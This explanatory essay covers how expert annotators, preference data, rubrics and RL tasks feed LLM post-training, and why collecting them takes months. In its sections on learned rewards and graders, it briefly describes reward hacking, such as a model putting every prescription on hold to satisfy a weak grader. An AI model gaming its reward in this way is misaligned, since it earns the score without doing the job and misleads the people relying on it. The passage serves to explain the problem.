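# Expert human annotation and preference data as a bottleneck in training large language models

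## What people contribute to post-training

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build it in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and acquires most of its knowledge and fluency. Post-training is everything after that. After pre-training alone, a model continues text instead of answering questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with a question about the capital of Germany. After post-training, the model answers that the capital is Paris.

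Pre-training uses text that already exists, but much of the material for post-training has to be created for the purpose. This is the work of annotators, people paid to write, compare, score or check material for training and testing models. Many work through data vendors, companies that recruit and manage annotators and sell the results to AI developers. This arrangement has led to a common claim in the AI industry that the supply of skilled people and their time limits how fast models improve, and that the labs with the most money and computing power can get around that limit sooner than others. Judging the claim requires knowing what annotators supply and how training uses it.

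A patient might ask a model, "I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for my sore knee?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, ibuprofen is a common painkiller, and taking them together raises the risk of serious bleeding. A pharmacist working as an annotator can help the model learn to answer such questions by supplying a demonstration, a comparison, a rubric, or a task with a grader.

### Writing the answer

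A demonstration is an answer written for the model to imitate. The pharmacist might write: "Not without checking first. Both medicines raise the risk of bleeding. Paracetamol is usually the safer choice, but ask whoever manages your warfarin."

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to reproduce that text. Write $x$ for the patient's question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the pharmacist's answer. The loss, the number that training drives down, is

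$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, assigns to the token the pharmacist wrote next. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, while one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3, so most of the correction comes from the pharmacist's tokens that the model rated unlikely. Lambert explains that this is the same loss as in pre-training, except that developers leave the prompt out of the sum so that the model learns to write the pharmacist's part and not the patient's.

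Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs good answers written in full, which takes a competent person some time. It also passes on only part of what that person knows, because the loss doesn't treat a warning about bleeding as more important than a friendly closing line, and the training examples don't include bad answers to avoid.

### Choosing between answers

According to Lambert, a core reason preference data works is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. So the developer has the model write two answers to the patient. Answer A is "Avoid ibuprofen unless your doctor agrees, because with warfarin it can cause bleeding. Paracetamol is usually safer." Answer B is "Yes, ibuprofen works well for knee pain. Take it with food." The pharmacist picks A, and the prompt, the two answers and the choice make up one item of preference data.

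Annotators often also record how much better the preferred answer is. In its early work, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used an eight-point scale that did not allow ties, but trained only on which answer was preferred. The preferred answer can still be wrong, because annotators only judge it to be better than the other one.

To learn from such choices, developers assume that each answer has a hidden score $r$ and that a higher score makes a win more likely. The usual formula is one that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

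$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If A has a score of 2 and B has a score of 0.5, the probability that an annotator prefers A is $e^{2} / (e^{2} + e^{0.5}) \approx 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65)$, or about 0.82. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 12 and 10.5 would also give 0.82, and equal scores would give 0.5.

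Nobody observes these scores, so developers train a second model to estimate them. This reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Its loss, averaged over a dataset $D$ of chosen answers $y_c$ and rejected answers $y_r$, is

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_c, y_r) \sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)\big]$$

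With the scores above, the reward model's loss when the pharmacist chooses A is $-\log 0.82$, or about 0.20. Had the pharmacist chosen B, the loss would have been 1.70, and training would have pushed the gap between the two scores about four and a half times as strongly, in the opposite direction. A careless click is therefore worse than a missing one, because a wrong label produces a large correction in the wrong direction where the reward model was already right.

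In *Lecture 8* of the textbook's companion course, Lambert points out that this one number combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste with the annotator's own culture and psychology.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score when the language model drifts far from its fine-tuned starting point, because the reward model's scores are reliable only on text similar to what annotators compared.

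No annotator takes part in this last step, so a fixed set of choices can steer training on any number of new answers. But if training pushes too hard, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, a failure that Lambert treats as unavoidable with a learned reward. Preference data also goes out of date in a way that demonstrations do not, because as the model changes, its answers look less and less like the ones the pharmacist saw. Developers therefore prefer on-policy data, meaning comparisons collected on answers from the current version of the model.

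*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for a separate reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, in which the best model's probability for each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Solving for the reward gives the log of the ratio between the trained model's and the starting model's probabilities for that answer, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so this term cancels when both answers are to the same prompt, and the language model can train directly on the comparisons.

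Each step of direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the most weight on pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as RLHF or better. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning run, but experts still have to choose between answers because it trains on the same preference data.

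### InstructGPT, the model for the pipeline

The sequence of demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning became standard with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and the data vendor Scale AI. They screened candidates by how closely their rankings and flagging of sensitive text matched the researchers' own, with a rough cutoff at 75% agreement. The researchers kept the team small so that they could answer questions about odd cases in a shared chat room.

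| Stage | Training prompts | What the contractors produced |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 13,000 | a written answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | about 33,000 | a ranking of several answers to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | nothing; the reward model scored the answers |

To save time, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt instead of comparing just two. Four answers contain 6 pairs and nine contain 36, so 33,000 prompts yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. That number overstates how many independent judgements the contractors made, because pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass. It improved once they processed all the pairs from a prompt together. The number of demonstrations also overstates the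 human effort, since the researchers built several training examples out of one contractor's instruction by recombining its parts. For prompts that contractors wrote, the average demonstration was only 38 tokens long, a sentence or two.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3.

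Ouyang and colleagues generally told contractors to skip evaluations for which they lacked the expertise. This was sensible in 2022, because nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing, and a careful generalist could rank the results. But it meant that a difficult question about warfarin, for example, could drop out of the dataset. The current argument about experts is largely about the kinds of questions that OpenAI could skip under this rule.

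### Rubrics and graded tasks

The pharmacist can also write down what a good answer has to contain. Such a list is a rubric. One template that Lambert reproduces, for science questions, asks for 7 to 20 criteria, with weights from 1 to 5 for good features and small negative weights for common mistakes. A shorter one for the patient's question might look like this, with the scores for the two answers above:

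| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the two medicines together raise the risk of bleeding | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Tells the patient to check with a professional before taking ibuprofen | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Names paracetamol as the usual alternative | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Lists warning signs of bleeding | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Implies that taking ibuprofen with food makes it safe | −2 | 0 | −2 |
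| Total | | 12 | −2 |

In training, another language model usually checks each answer against the criteria, and the total score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. The pharmacist's choice between A and B applied only to those two answers, whereas the rubric can be used to score any number of them. It also states the pharmacist's reasons, which a reward model would have to infer from many choices. Its weakness is that only the listed criteria count, so an answer that met every criterion for a good answer but also recommended a dangerous dose of paracetamol would still get full marks.

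Besides answering questions, pharmacists can write tasks for reinforcement learning (RL). To train a model to review prescriptions, for example, a lab's engineers might build a simulated pharmacy system, called an RL environment, in which the model can search patient files and put prescriptions on hold. The pharmacist then supplies tasks for it. A task might include a file with nine prescriptions, an instruction to hold any that the pharmacy should not dispense, and a grader that checks the file afterwards. A score that a program can compute is called a verifiable reward. Lambert gives the simplest examples, which come from mathematics and programming. In mathematics a program compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against tests. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The rest of the training works much as in RLHF, with the grader replacing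 the reward model.

Barber and Denain describe such products in a newsletter post for the research group Epoch AI, drawing on interviews with 18 people at environment startups and AI labs. Their examples include copies of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal, which financial analysts use. A task in the Excel copy might be to build a table of revenue by region from raw data, and a grader would compare the result with a reference solution.

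Good tasks are hard to write. Common training algorithms compare the model's attempts at a task with one another, so the model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The grader also has to withstand reward hacking, where the model earns the score without doing the job. In the pharmacy task, a grader that checked only whether the ibuprofen was on hold would reward a model that put all nine prescriptions on hold. The pharmacist has to anticipate this flaw, or find it in the results and fix it. One founder told Barber and Denain that a sound grader takes many rounds of testing and fixing.

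Demand has moved toward this kind of work. Lambert reports that early post-training relied on carefully written answers, whereas human effort, apart from preference data, now goes mainly into writing prompts and into challenging tasks at the edge of what models can do. Data vendors such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to sell mostly labelled data, now also sell environments, and the subjects have spread from mathematics and code to office work such as expense reports and customer records. Some of the people who told Barber and Denain about this growth sell environments, which is a reason for caution about its size, but published training recipes are consistent with this shift. The training of Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, added a stage of verifiable rewards after the fine-tuning and preference stages, and the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 then centred on such rewards.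 R1's last stage still used preference data, through reward models for general questions.

### What makes an input a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits output, so that more of it would speed progress while more of the other inputs would do little. The test is to add a tenth more of one input, hold the rest fixed, and see how much faster the models improve. People often call an input a bottleneck because it costs a lot, but its share of the budget doesn't show whether it is one. Computing power can take most of a lab's money even when extra chips would sit idle for lack of good tasks, which may be only a small part of the budget. Barber and Denain describe a similar situation. They call the making of tasks and environments a key bottleneck, although labs spend far less on environments than on computing power.

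However, a cheap bottleneck should not last. If a lab could double its supply of good tasks next month for a small part of its budget, it would do so, and keep buying more until something else ran short. Anyone who argues that a cheap input limits progress therefore needs to explain why money doesn't quickly fix the shortage. Perhaps there are too few of the right people, or they take months to find and train, or the quality of the work falls as the project grows.

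It also matters whether the other inputs can stand in for the scarce one. Suppose that a model can usefully spend 10 units of computing power on each task, and that anything beyond this is wasted. A lab has 1,000 tasks and 20,000 units:

$$\text{tasks put to full use} = \min\left(\text{tasks}, \ \frac{\text{computing power}}{10}\right) = \min(1000,\ 2000) = 1000$$

Half of the computing power is idle, so doubling it would add no useful training, but doubling the number of tasks would double the useful training. If the lab instead had 5,000 tasks and the same 20,000 units of computing power, it could train on only 2,000 of them, and hiring more pharmacists would not help. A lab needs both tasks and computing power, and the bottleneck depends on how much of each it has. In real training the limit is less abrupt, since extra computing power on an old task usually adds a little more benefit.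 But Barber and Denain's concern that labs waste computing power on poor tasks fits this case.

A language model might also write pharmacy tasks, each teaching half as much as one of the pharmacist's. A lab that has 1,000 of the pharmacist's tasks and needs the equivalent of 2,000 could then fill the gap with 2,000 machine-written ones. In that situation there is no bottleneck, even if the pharmacist is expensive and hard to find. But if the machine-written tasks teach nothing about the hardest cases, the lab still has to wait for the pharmacist to write tasks for those. Much of the disagreement about expert data is over which of these two situations labs are in, and the answer may differ between a chat about painkillers and a hospital's records.

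### Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay on how fast AI could speed up its own development, distinguishes several kinds of data shortage. In a shortage of quantity, a lab needs more of what it already has, such as more coding environments at the same level of difficulty. For the pharmacy model, that would mean more questions like the one about warfarin. In a shortage of quality, the lab needs better examples of the same skill. It might have plenty of answers about drug interactions from generalists who looked the drugs up, but need answers from someone who has managed patients on warfarin for years.

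A shortage of coverage means the data entirely lacks some needed knowledge or skill. Forethought gives the example of a lab that has many finished financial models in Excel but no record of an expert building one step by step. A similar case in pharmacy would be a lab that has thousands of completed prescription reviews but no record of how the pharmacists did them, such as which file they opened first or what prompted them to call the doctor.

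Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage need different remedies. More annotators of the same kind, or more machine-written examples, can relieve a shortage of quantity. Improving quality requires better annotators or stricter filtering, and Forethought notes that vendors such as Scale AI have moved from crowdsourced workers to credentialed specialists. Gaps in coverage are harder to fix because the lab first has to notice that a skill is missing, then find someone who has it, and then get that person to record steps they normally carry out without writing them down.

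## Why collecting annotation takes months

After a lab has identified a skill its model lacks and found someone who has it, the lab still has to buy the data. Lambert describes a small contract for preference data, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers comparisons over six weeks. The whole purchase takes longer, because the lab also has to find a vendor, write instructions, wait for annotators to become available and use the data afterwards. A pharmacist can choose between two answers about warfarin in a few minutes, so most of the delay has causes other than the judging itself.

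### From the first call to the last batch

Vendors can organise only so many annotators at once, so a new or small buyer may have to wait. According to Lambert, vendors plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, and buyers have to book work in mathematics or coding weeks in advance. A lab can't always move its slot if it realises it would do better to collect the data later, on an improved model.

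Once the contract is settled, the lab and the vendor agree on instructions. *Writing great instructions*, a guide by the data vendor Mercor for its customers, recommends a document with the project's purpose, the steps of the work, a style guide, a rubric for grading the annotators' work and plenty of examples. The first version usually needs revision. Mercor advises customers to try a couple of tasks before writing down the steps, and warns that the first few tasks often expose inconsistencies. Annotators' questions then go into a shared spreadsheet, and the answers go into the next version of the instructions.

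Suppose the first version of the instructions for the warfarin questions doesn't specify whether "ask your doctor" is better than naming a safer painkiller. Pharmacists will disagree until somebody makes a rule. Comparisons from before and after the rule will then follow different standards, so Mercor recommends recording which version of the instructions applied to each task. The sample project in Mercor's guide, for ordinary chatbot demonstrations, lasts three months. Mercor sells this kind of work, so it has no reason to exaggerate how long it takes.

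Next, the lab runs a pilot, buying a small sample, often from several vendors, and checking it by hand. The full data then arrives in weekly batches. The lab reviews each batch, sends comments back to the annotators and trains a model on the data to see whether it helps. It throws out much of the data from the first weeks, when it and the vendor are still correcting misunderstandings. Lambert aims for a visible improvement by the fourth or fifth week, which leaves only a week or two to make changes if there is none.

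Reading the data reveals less about its quality than training a model on it. In *Llama 2* (2023), Touvron and colleagues at Meta report that demonstrations from different vendors and platforms led to markedly different results in the trained model. Delivery can also be a problem. Lambert writes that some vendors handed over the data they owed only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

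### Hugging Face's purchase

In 2023 Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, tried to reproduce InstructGPT's training on openly available models. A member of its team described the attempt that autumn in a Stanford CS25 lecture, *Recipe for Training Helpful Chatbots*.

The team ran a pilot with Surge, Scale AI and an Amazon service, and chose Surge for the demonstrations because its prompts were closest in length to InstructGPT's. It bought 10,000, split among task types in roughly the same proportions as OpenAI's. Its chat prompts were among the shortest in the set, while OpenAI's were among the longest, but the team looked closely at this difference only after training models on the demonstrations. A follow-up experiment suggested that length mattered little, but by then it was too late to change the order. Scores on standard tests levelled off after a few thousand examples.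 Hugging Face released a dataset of this size and design as No Robots, which its *Dataset Card for No Robots* describes as the work of skilled human annotators.

Preference data caused more trouble. For the pilot, vendors' annotators compared answers to 300 prompts, and the speaker disagreed with most of their choices. The team then rated about 100 pairs itself, and its members barely agreed with one another. The team's models were so weak that both answers were often bad, and people were breaking ties arbitrarily.

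The team collected 20,000 conversations, averaging four turns each. Every week the annotators talked to the latest model and chose between its answers. The team then retrained the model on those choices and gave the annotators the new version. A week or two after collection began, Meta published the Llama 2 paper, and the team switched from an eight-point rating scale to Meta's simpler four-point one.

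Lambert, who worked at Hugging Face at the time, describes the outcome in *Futures of the data foundry business model*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects. Hugging Face was buying human preference data for the first time and wasn't ready to train on it, so it saw no meaningful gains on its evaluations. The contract continued anyway, and in the last weeks annotators were still comparing answers from models the team didn't trust. The team trained Zephyr, the chatbot it released that autumn, on machine-generated demonstrations and AI feedback instead.

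More annotators would not have helped Hugging Face, because it lacked a training process that could turn their choices into a better model. Its data was delivered over six weeks, and Stanford CS25's speaker put the combined cost of the conversations and demonstrations at about half a million dollars. Lambert's example in the textbook matches both figures, so it probably draws heavily on this one purchase, and its timeline may be a less reliable guide to others. Lambert adds that much larger contracts can look quite different.

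### Why comparisons go out of date

Hugging Face could not have paused to fix its training process and then used the same comparisons a year later, because its newer models would no longer have given the answers being compared.

Suppose the first version of a pharmacy model often omits the risk of bleeding. The pharmacist prefers the answers that mention it, and the reward model learns to score them highly. After training, the new version mentions the risk every time. Its answers now differ in other ways, such as whether they suggest a suitable alternative or put the warning after five paragraphs of background. The reward model has seen few pairs that differ in these ways, so its scores for them are little better than guesses, and further training relies on those scores.

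*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that collecting more comparisons of the old model's answers doesn't solve this. No reward model can match human judgement everywhere, so training finds the best fit for the answers in its dataset. The best fit for the old model's answers is generally not the best fit for the new model's, so RLHF can fail to reach the best possible model even with unlimited old data.

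The three researchers propose to reuse the old labels by giving more weight to the pairs that the new model would still be likely to write:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_c \mid x)\ \pi_{\text{new}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_c \mid x)\ \pi_{\text{old}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to write each of the two answers, the pair counts four times as much as before, and if it is a tenth as likely, the pair counts a hundredth as much. In experiments on summarisation and chatbot answers, retraining the reward model with these weights at intervals gave better results than standard RLHF or DPO, without any new labels. But the guarantee that Ackermann and colleagues prove gets weaker as the largest weight grows, and the further a model moves from its old answers, the more the estimate depends on a few pairs. Fresh comparisons would solve the problem, but collecting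 them is slow and expensive, which is why the researchers looked for an alternative.

Ageing also limits how much data vendors can resell. In Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service*, Lambert considers a firm that buys $20 million of preference data and resells it to several customers. The main obstacle is that each customer needs comparisons of its own model's answers. The firm could have the customer's model answer the old prompts, but someone would still have to choose between the new answers.

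Demonstrations don't go out of date in this way, and Lambert describes buying them as less time-sensitive. Tasks for reinforcement learning don't depend on a particular model's answers either, though they can become too easy as a model improves.

### Llama 2's weekly batches

Llama 2 is the best-documented case of a lab collecting comparisons on a schedule. Touvron and colleagues collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches.

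| Batch | Comparisons | Average tokens per example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 547 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 653 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 662 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 724 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,008 |

The first seven batches contained about a fifth of the total, and the last three contained 45%. Touvron and colleagues explain that they added annotators over time and that the annotators worked faster as they got used to the task. Even with Meta's budget, the project took weeks to reach its full rate of collection.

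The team collected comparisons weekly because the chat model's answers changed as it improved, and a reward model that had not seen the new kind of answer could quickly lose accuracy. Before each new round of tuning, they gathered comparisons of answers from the latest version. They trained five successive versions this way.

As the model improved, the share of pairs that annotators rated as nearly equal rose sharply over the 14 batches, because two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. On Meta's own helpfulness test, the reward model matched people's preference on 80.7% of pairs when they had called one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7%, little better than chance, when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. A comparison from a late batch could therefore carry less information than one from an early batch, even though it took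 at least as long to read.

Old comparisons still had some use. Meta first trained its reward models on public datasets of other models' answers while it waited for its own data, and kept those datasets in the training data because they did no harm. For its next generation of models, Meta ran six rounds of post-training and collected new comparisons in each, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It trained the reward model on all the comparisons gathered so far, but relied mainly on the latest batches for DPO. It also dropped pairs that annotators had rated as close, so some of the work it paid for was not used in training.

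### How much freshness matters

Meta's reports explain why it kept collecting annotations but don't measure what would have happened if it had stopped. Research from 2025 and 2026 comes closer to measuring this, and its results are mixed.

In *CroCo* (2026), EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, from training on pairs of answers that another model had written. With pairs of its own answers, the same method did better in 10 of 14 settings. *RewardBench 2* (2025) covers a related problem, using each of 17 reward models to train the same language model. Reward models built from a different model family than the language model, or trained on a different mix of prompts, did much worse, and some with top scores on the benchmark gave no improvement. Lambert cites this result in support of on-policy data, but the support is indirect because the experiment varied where the reward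 models came from, not how old their comparisons were.

Other experiments found that a model's own answers are not always the best training material. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), Mistral-Base, a model with very little post-training, learned more from pairs written by a much stronger model than from its own. Models that had already been through instruction training learned more from their own pairs. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) also concludes that the better source depends on the stage of training. This suggests that an early model gains more from seeing better answers than it could write, while a later one needs corrections to its own answers. Frontier labs mostly work on later-stage models, although the models in these experiments were much smaller.

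The benefit of on-policy data also depends on the subject. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that it helps mostly where answers are right or wrong, as in mathematics, and makes little difference in open-ended work such as creative writing. This helps labs because a program can often check fresh mathematics answers without an annotator. The warfarin question falls between these cases because an answer can get facts wrong, but no program can check them.

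Updating the model far more often than once a week would keep the comparisons fresher. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind updated both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter language model after every 64 comparisons. They also had the system choose pairs whose outcome it was unsure about. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched ordinary RLHF that used 200,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers. Fresher comparisons don't account for all of the gain, because part of it came from choosing informative pairs and from a change to the training rule.

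A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro made these choices in place of human annotators, and it answered instantly. Collecting 20,000 comparisons in groups of 64 takes about 312 rounds, which would take six years at one round a week. To use the method with people, a lab would need annotators on call all day, each answering within minutes.

A lab can also ask people about fewer of the fresh answers. In *AERO* (2026), the latest model writes 20 answers to each prompt, and a group of reward models judges pairs of them. If the reward models agree on a pair, the language model learns from their label; otherwise, the pair goes to an outside judge. The reward models learn only from the outside judge's labels, since otherwise they would gradually train on their own mistakes.

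### Which delays money can remove

Tasks for reinforcement learning take much longer to write than comparisons take to make, so hiring should help more there. Suppose that a lab wants 1,000 prescription-review tasks, that each takes a pharmacist 8 hours, and that it has 50 pharmacists who can each spare 15 hours a week:

$$\frac{1000 \times 8}{50 \times 15} = \frac{8000}{750} \approx 10.7 \text{ weeks}$$

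With 100 pharmacists, the writing takes about 5.3 weeks, but adding pharmacists doesn't shorten the other stages in proportion. Suppose the instructions and the pilot take three weeks, the final review takes two, and training a model on the tasks and testing it takes another two.

| Pharmacists | Weeks of writing | Weeks in total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.7 | 17.7 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 12.3 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 9.7 |
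| 400 | 1.3 | 8.3 |

Hiring eight times as many pharmacists reduces the total time by only a little more than half. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes every new pharmacist works at full speed from the first day, which Meta's annotators did not. Paying the original 50 to work 30 hours a week would save as much time as hiring 50 more, with nobody new to train, if they could take that time off from their other jobs.

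Money can also shorten some of the remaining seven weeks, by paying for more reviewers to check tasks and more computing power to finish the test run sooner. The pilot is harder to rush because its purpose is to find problems with the instructions, and the lab has to see some finished work before it can fix them.

Preference data adds another delay, because annotators can't compare a model's answers before the model exists. If each round takes a week of labelling and a week of training, six rounds take 12 weeks. Doubling the number of annotators could cut that to 9 weeks, but adding more can't bring it below 6 unless training also gets faster.

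A lab can, however, overlap its projects. While one group of pharmacists writes tasks, another can start the pilot for the next set, so finished tasks arrive every week even though each set took four months. Long lead times then affect how quickly the lab can respond to a newly discovered weakness much more than how much data it receives in a year. Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez said, in Surge publicity quoted by Interconnects, that collecting human data through Surge had come to resemble "launching a job on a cluster". That speed depends on having trained annotators and tested instructions ready. A lab that moves from everyday chat to hospital prescriptions has to find new annotators and develop new instructions.

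## Which tasks need experts, and why experts are scarce

Even a model for hospital prescriptions needs a pharmacist for only some judgements. Pharmacists know far more than most people about drug interactions, but other people can judge equally well how friendly a chatbot should sound. Whether experts are scarce therefore depends partly on how many judgements only they can make.

### What an annotator's judgement is for

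Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that annotators can play, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under extension, annotators apply the developers' own preferences to cases that the developers have no time to judge. If an annotator and a developer disagree, the developer is right by definition. InstructGPT worked this way, and OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

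Annotators who supply evidence tell developers something new, so a disagreement gives the developers a reason to change their minds. Coyne's example is Anthropic's early work, in which crowdworkers mostly interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and Anthropic did not filter them by agreement.

Annotators with authority settle a question because they represent the people it affects, much as a jury does. Jury learning, a method from 2022, applies this idea to deciding whether a comment is toxic, a question that may have no correct answer. The developer chooses which groups of annotators decide, and in what proportions.

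The warfarin question raises issues of each kind:

| Question about the model's answer | Role | Who should judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does it follow the lab's guidelines on tone and length? | Extension | Anyone who has learned the guidelines |
| Is paracetamol really the safer choice? | Evidence | A pharmacist or doctor |
| How far should the model help an adult who understands the risk and wants ibuprofen anyway? | Authority | A representative sample of the public |

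Professional expertise matters most when annotators provide evidence about facts. Judging tone means following the lab's guidelines, so a pharmacist who ignores them is a poor annotator. A panel of pharmacists would also lack the authority to decide how free patients should be to take risks, because pharmacists don't represent patients. Some factual questions don't need professionals either, since a lab that wants to know what most people find offensive needs a cross-section of people. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and designing the process for each one, which would let a lab reserve its pharmacists for the factual questions that need their expertise.

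Judgements that serve as evidence about facts are also the hardest to check. OpenAI's researchers could test contractors against their own labels because they already knew which answers they wanted. Engineers who can't tell whether a pharmacist is right about warfarin need a second pharmacist, so checking each expert judgement takes more expert time. If the engineers instead drop every pharmacist who disagrees with them, they keep those who confirm what they already believed. Coyne calls this sort of clash between a lab's aims and its methods "self-defeat".

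Developers recognise experts mainly by their work history. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of 1,346 professional tasks, required contributors to have at least three years of practical experience and dropped those whose work was weak or inconsistent. For the hardest tasks, Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted writers who know their field and have also spent a lot of time with frontier models, because a task is useful only if current models struggle with it. A pharmacist with twenty years' experience who has never used a chatbot won't know which prescriptions it gets wrong. One researcher thought that a very heavy user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, might have a better sense than an AI researcher of what models can't yet do.

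As models improve, experts also have to find harder questions to challenge them. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 annotators for a 2026 feature in The Verge (excerpted by Longreads). One of them, who has a master's degree in linguistics, had steady work writing rubrics for questions the model would get wrong. By late 2025 the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, and his output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best. Everyone else on the project slowed down too, and the project ended.

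### What expert datasets took to build

AI labs rarely publish how they make their training data. Benchmarks, the sets of tasks that developers use to test models, are better documented and take similar work to make.

HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of medical conversations, scores answers with rubrics. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the physicians came from 60 countries. The average is about 19 conversations and 185 criteria per physician, which is manageable for one doctor, but OpenAI had to recruit and coordinate 262 of them.

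OpenAI's next large benchmark, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covered many more professions, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and the work a professional produced in response. Contributors needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Every task then went through at least three human reviews, and five on average.

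A GDPval task takes a professional seven hours on average, and a few take weeks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours for the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, so some very long tasks probably raise the average. It also introduces 83 newer tasks created by the data vendor Snorkel AI, which have a median of 4 hours.

Grading also takes expert time. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals compare models' work with a human's, and each comparison took over an hour. They collected nine comparisons on each of the 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, which is about a year of full-time work for one person. The true figure may be lower, since graders sometimes ranked more than two pieces of work at once. GDPval also leaves out some of the work that would be hardest to capture, such as tasks that depend on proprietary software, talking to colleagues or extensive tacit knowledge, the know-how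 that people use but have never written down.

In *BigFinanceBench*, Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how a professional rubric dataset was built. Most of them work at Rogo, which makes AI for finance. Between September 2025 and March 2026, 52 experts, mostly current and former investment bankers and private equity investors, wrote 928 questions with 15,656 criteria. One question is whether the adjusted operating profit reported by Dayforce, a software company, is too high if capitalised software spending is counted as a real cost. The answer is short (yes, by $90.1 million), but the rubric has 30 criteria for the steps an analyst would take to reach it, starting with finding the right company and financial year.

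Before submitting a question, the author tried it on several frontier AI systems and recorded how they failed. A panel of 12 other experts then checked the answers and rubrics, and rejected questions that only combined simple lookups. In the surviving review records, 81% of the questions received substantive comments or corrections, so even experienced bankers with clear rules usually needed a second expert. The 52 authors averaged 18 questions each over roughly half a year, or less than one a week.

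Other datasets took a similar amount of effort. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026) took about 1,200 person-hours to build 20 sets of six finance tasks, or 10 hours per task. For *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts worked in turn on each problem, for $44 to $74 each.

Axios' *New gig alert* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI also had former investment bankers training its models to do Wall Street's entry-level work. Much of that work is building financial models in spreadsheets. Former bankers can record how they build a financial model step by step, which can fill the gap in coverage that Forethought described, and unlike current bankers they have time to do it.

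Experts may not have to write every rubric themselves. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), three experienced analysts compared machine-written and expert-written rubrics on 45 finance questions, without knowing which was which. All three preferred the machine-written rubrics overall, and a majority favoured the expert's rubric on only five questions. The analysts were in-house staff, which is a reason for some caution. The system also relied on expert guidance, and only experienced analysts could judge its results. If the finding holds elsewhere, machine-written rubrics would save experts more time on writing than on checking.

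### Pay and numbers

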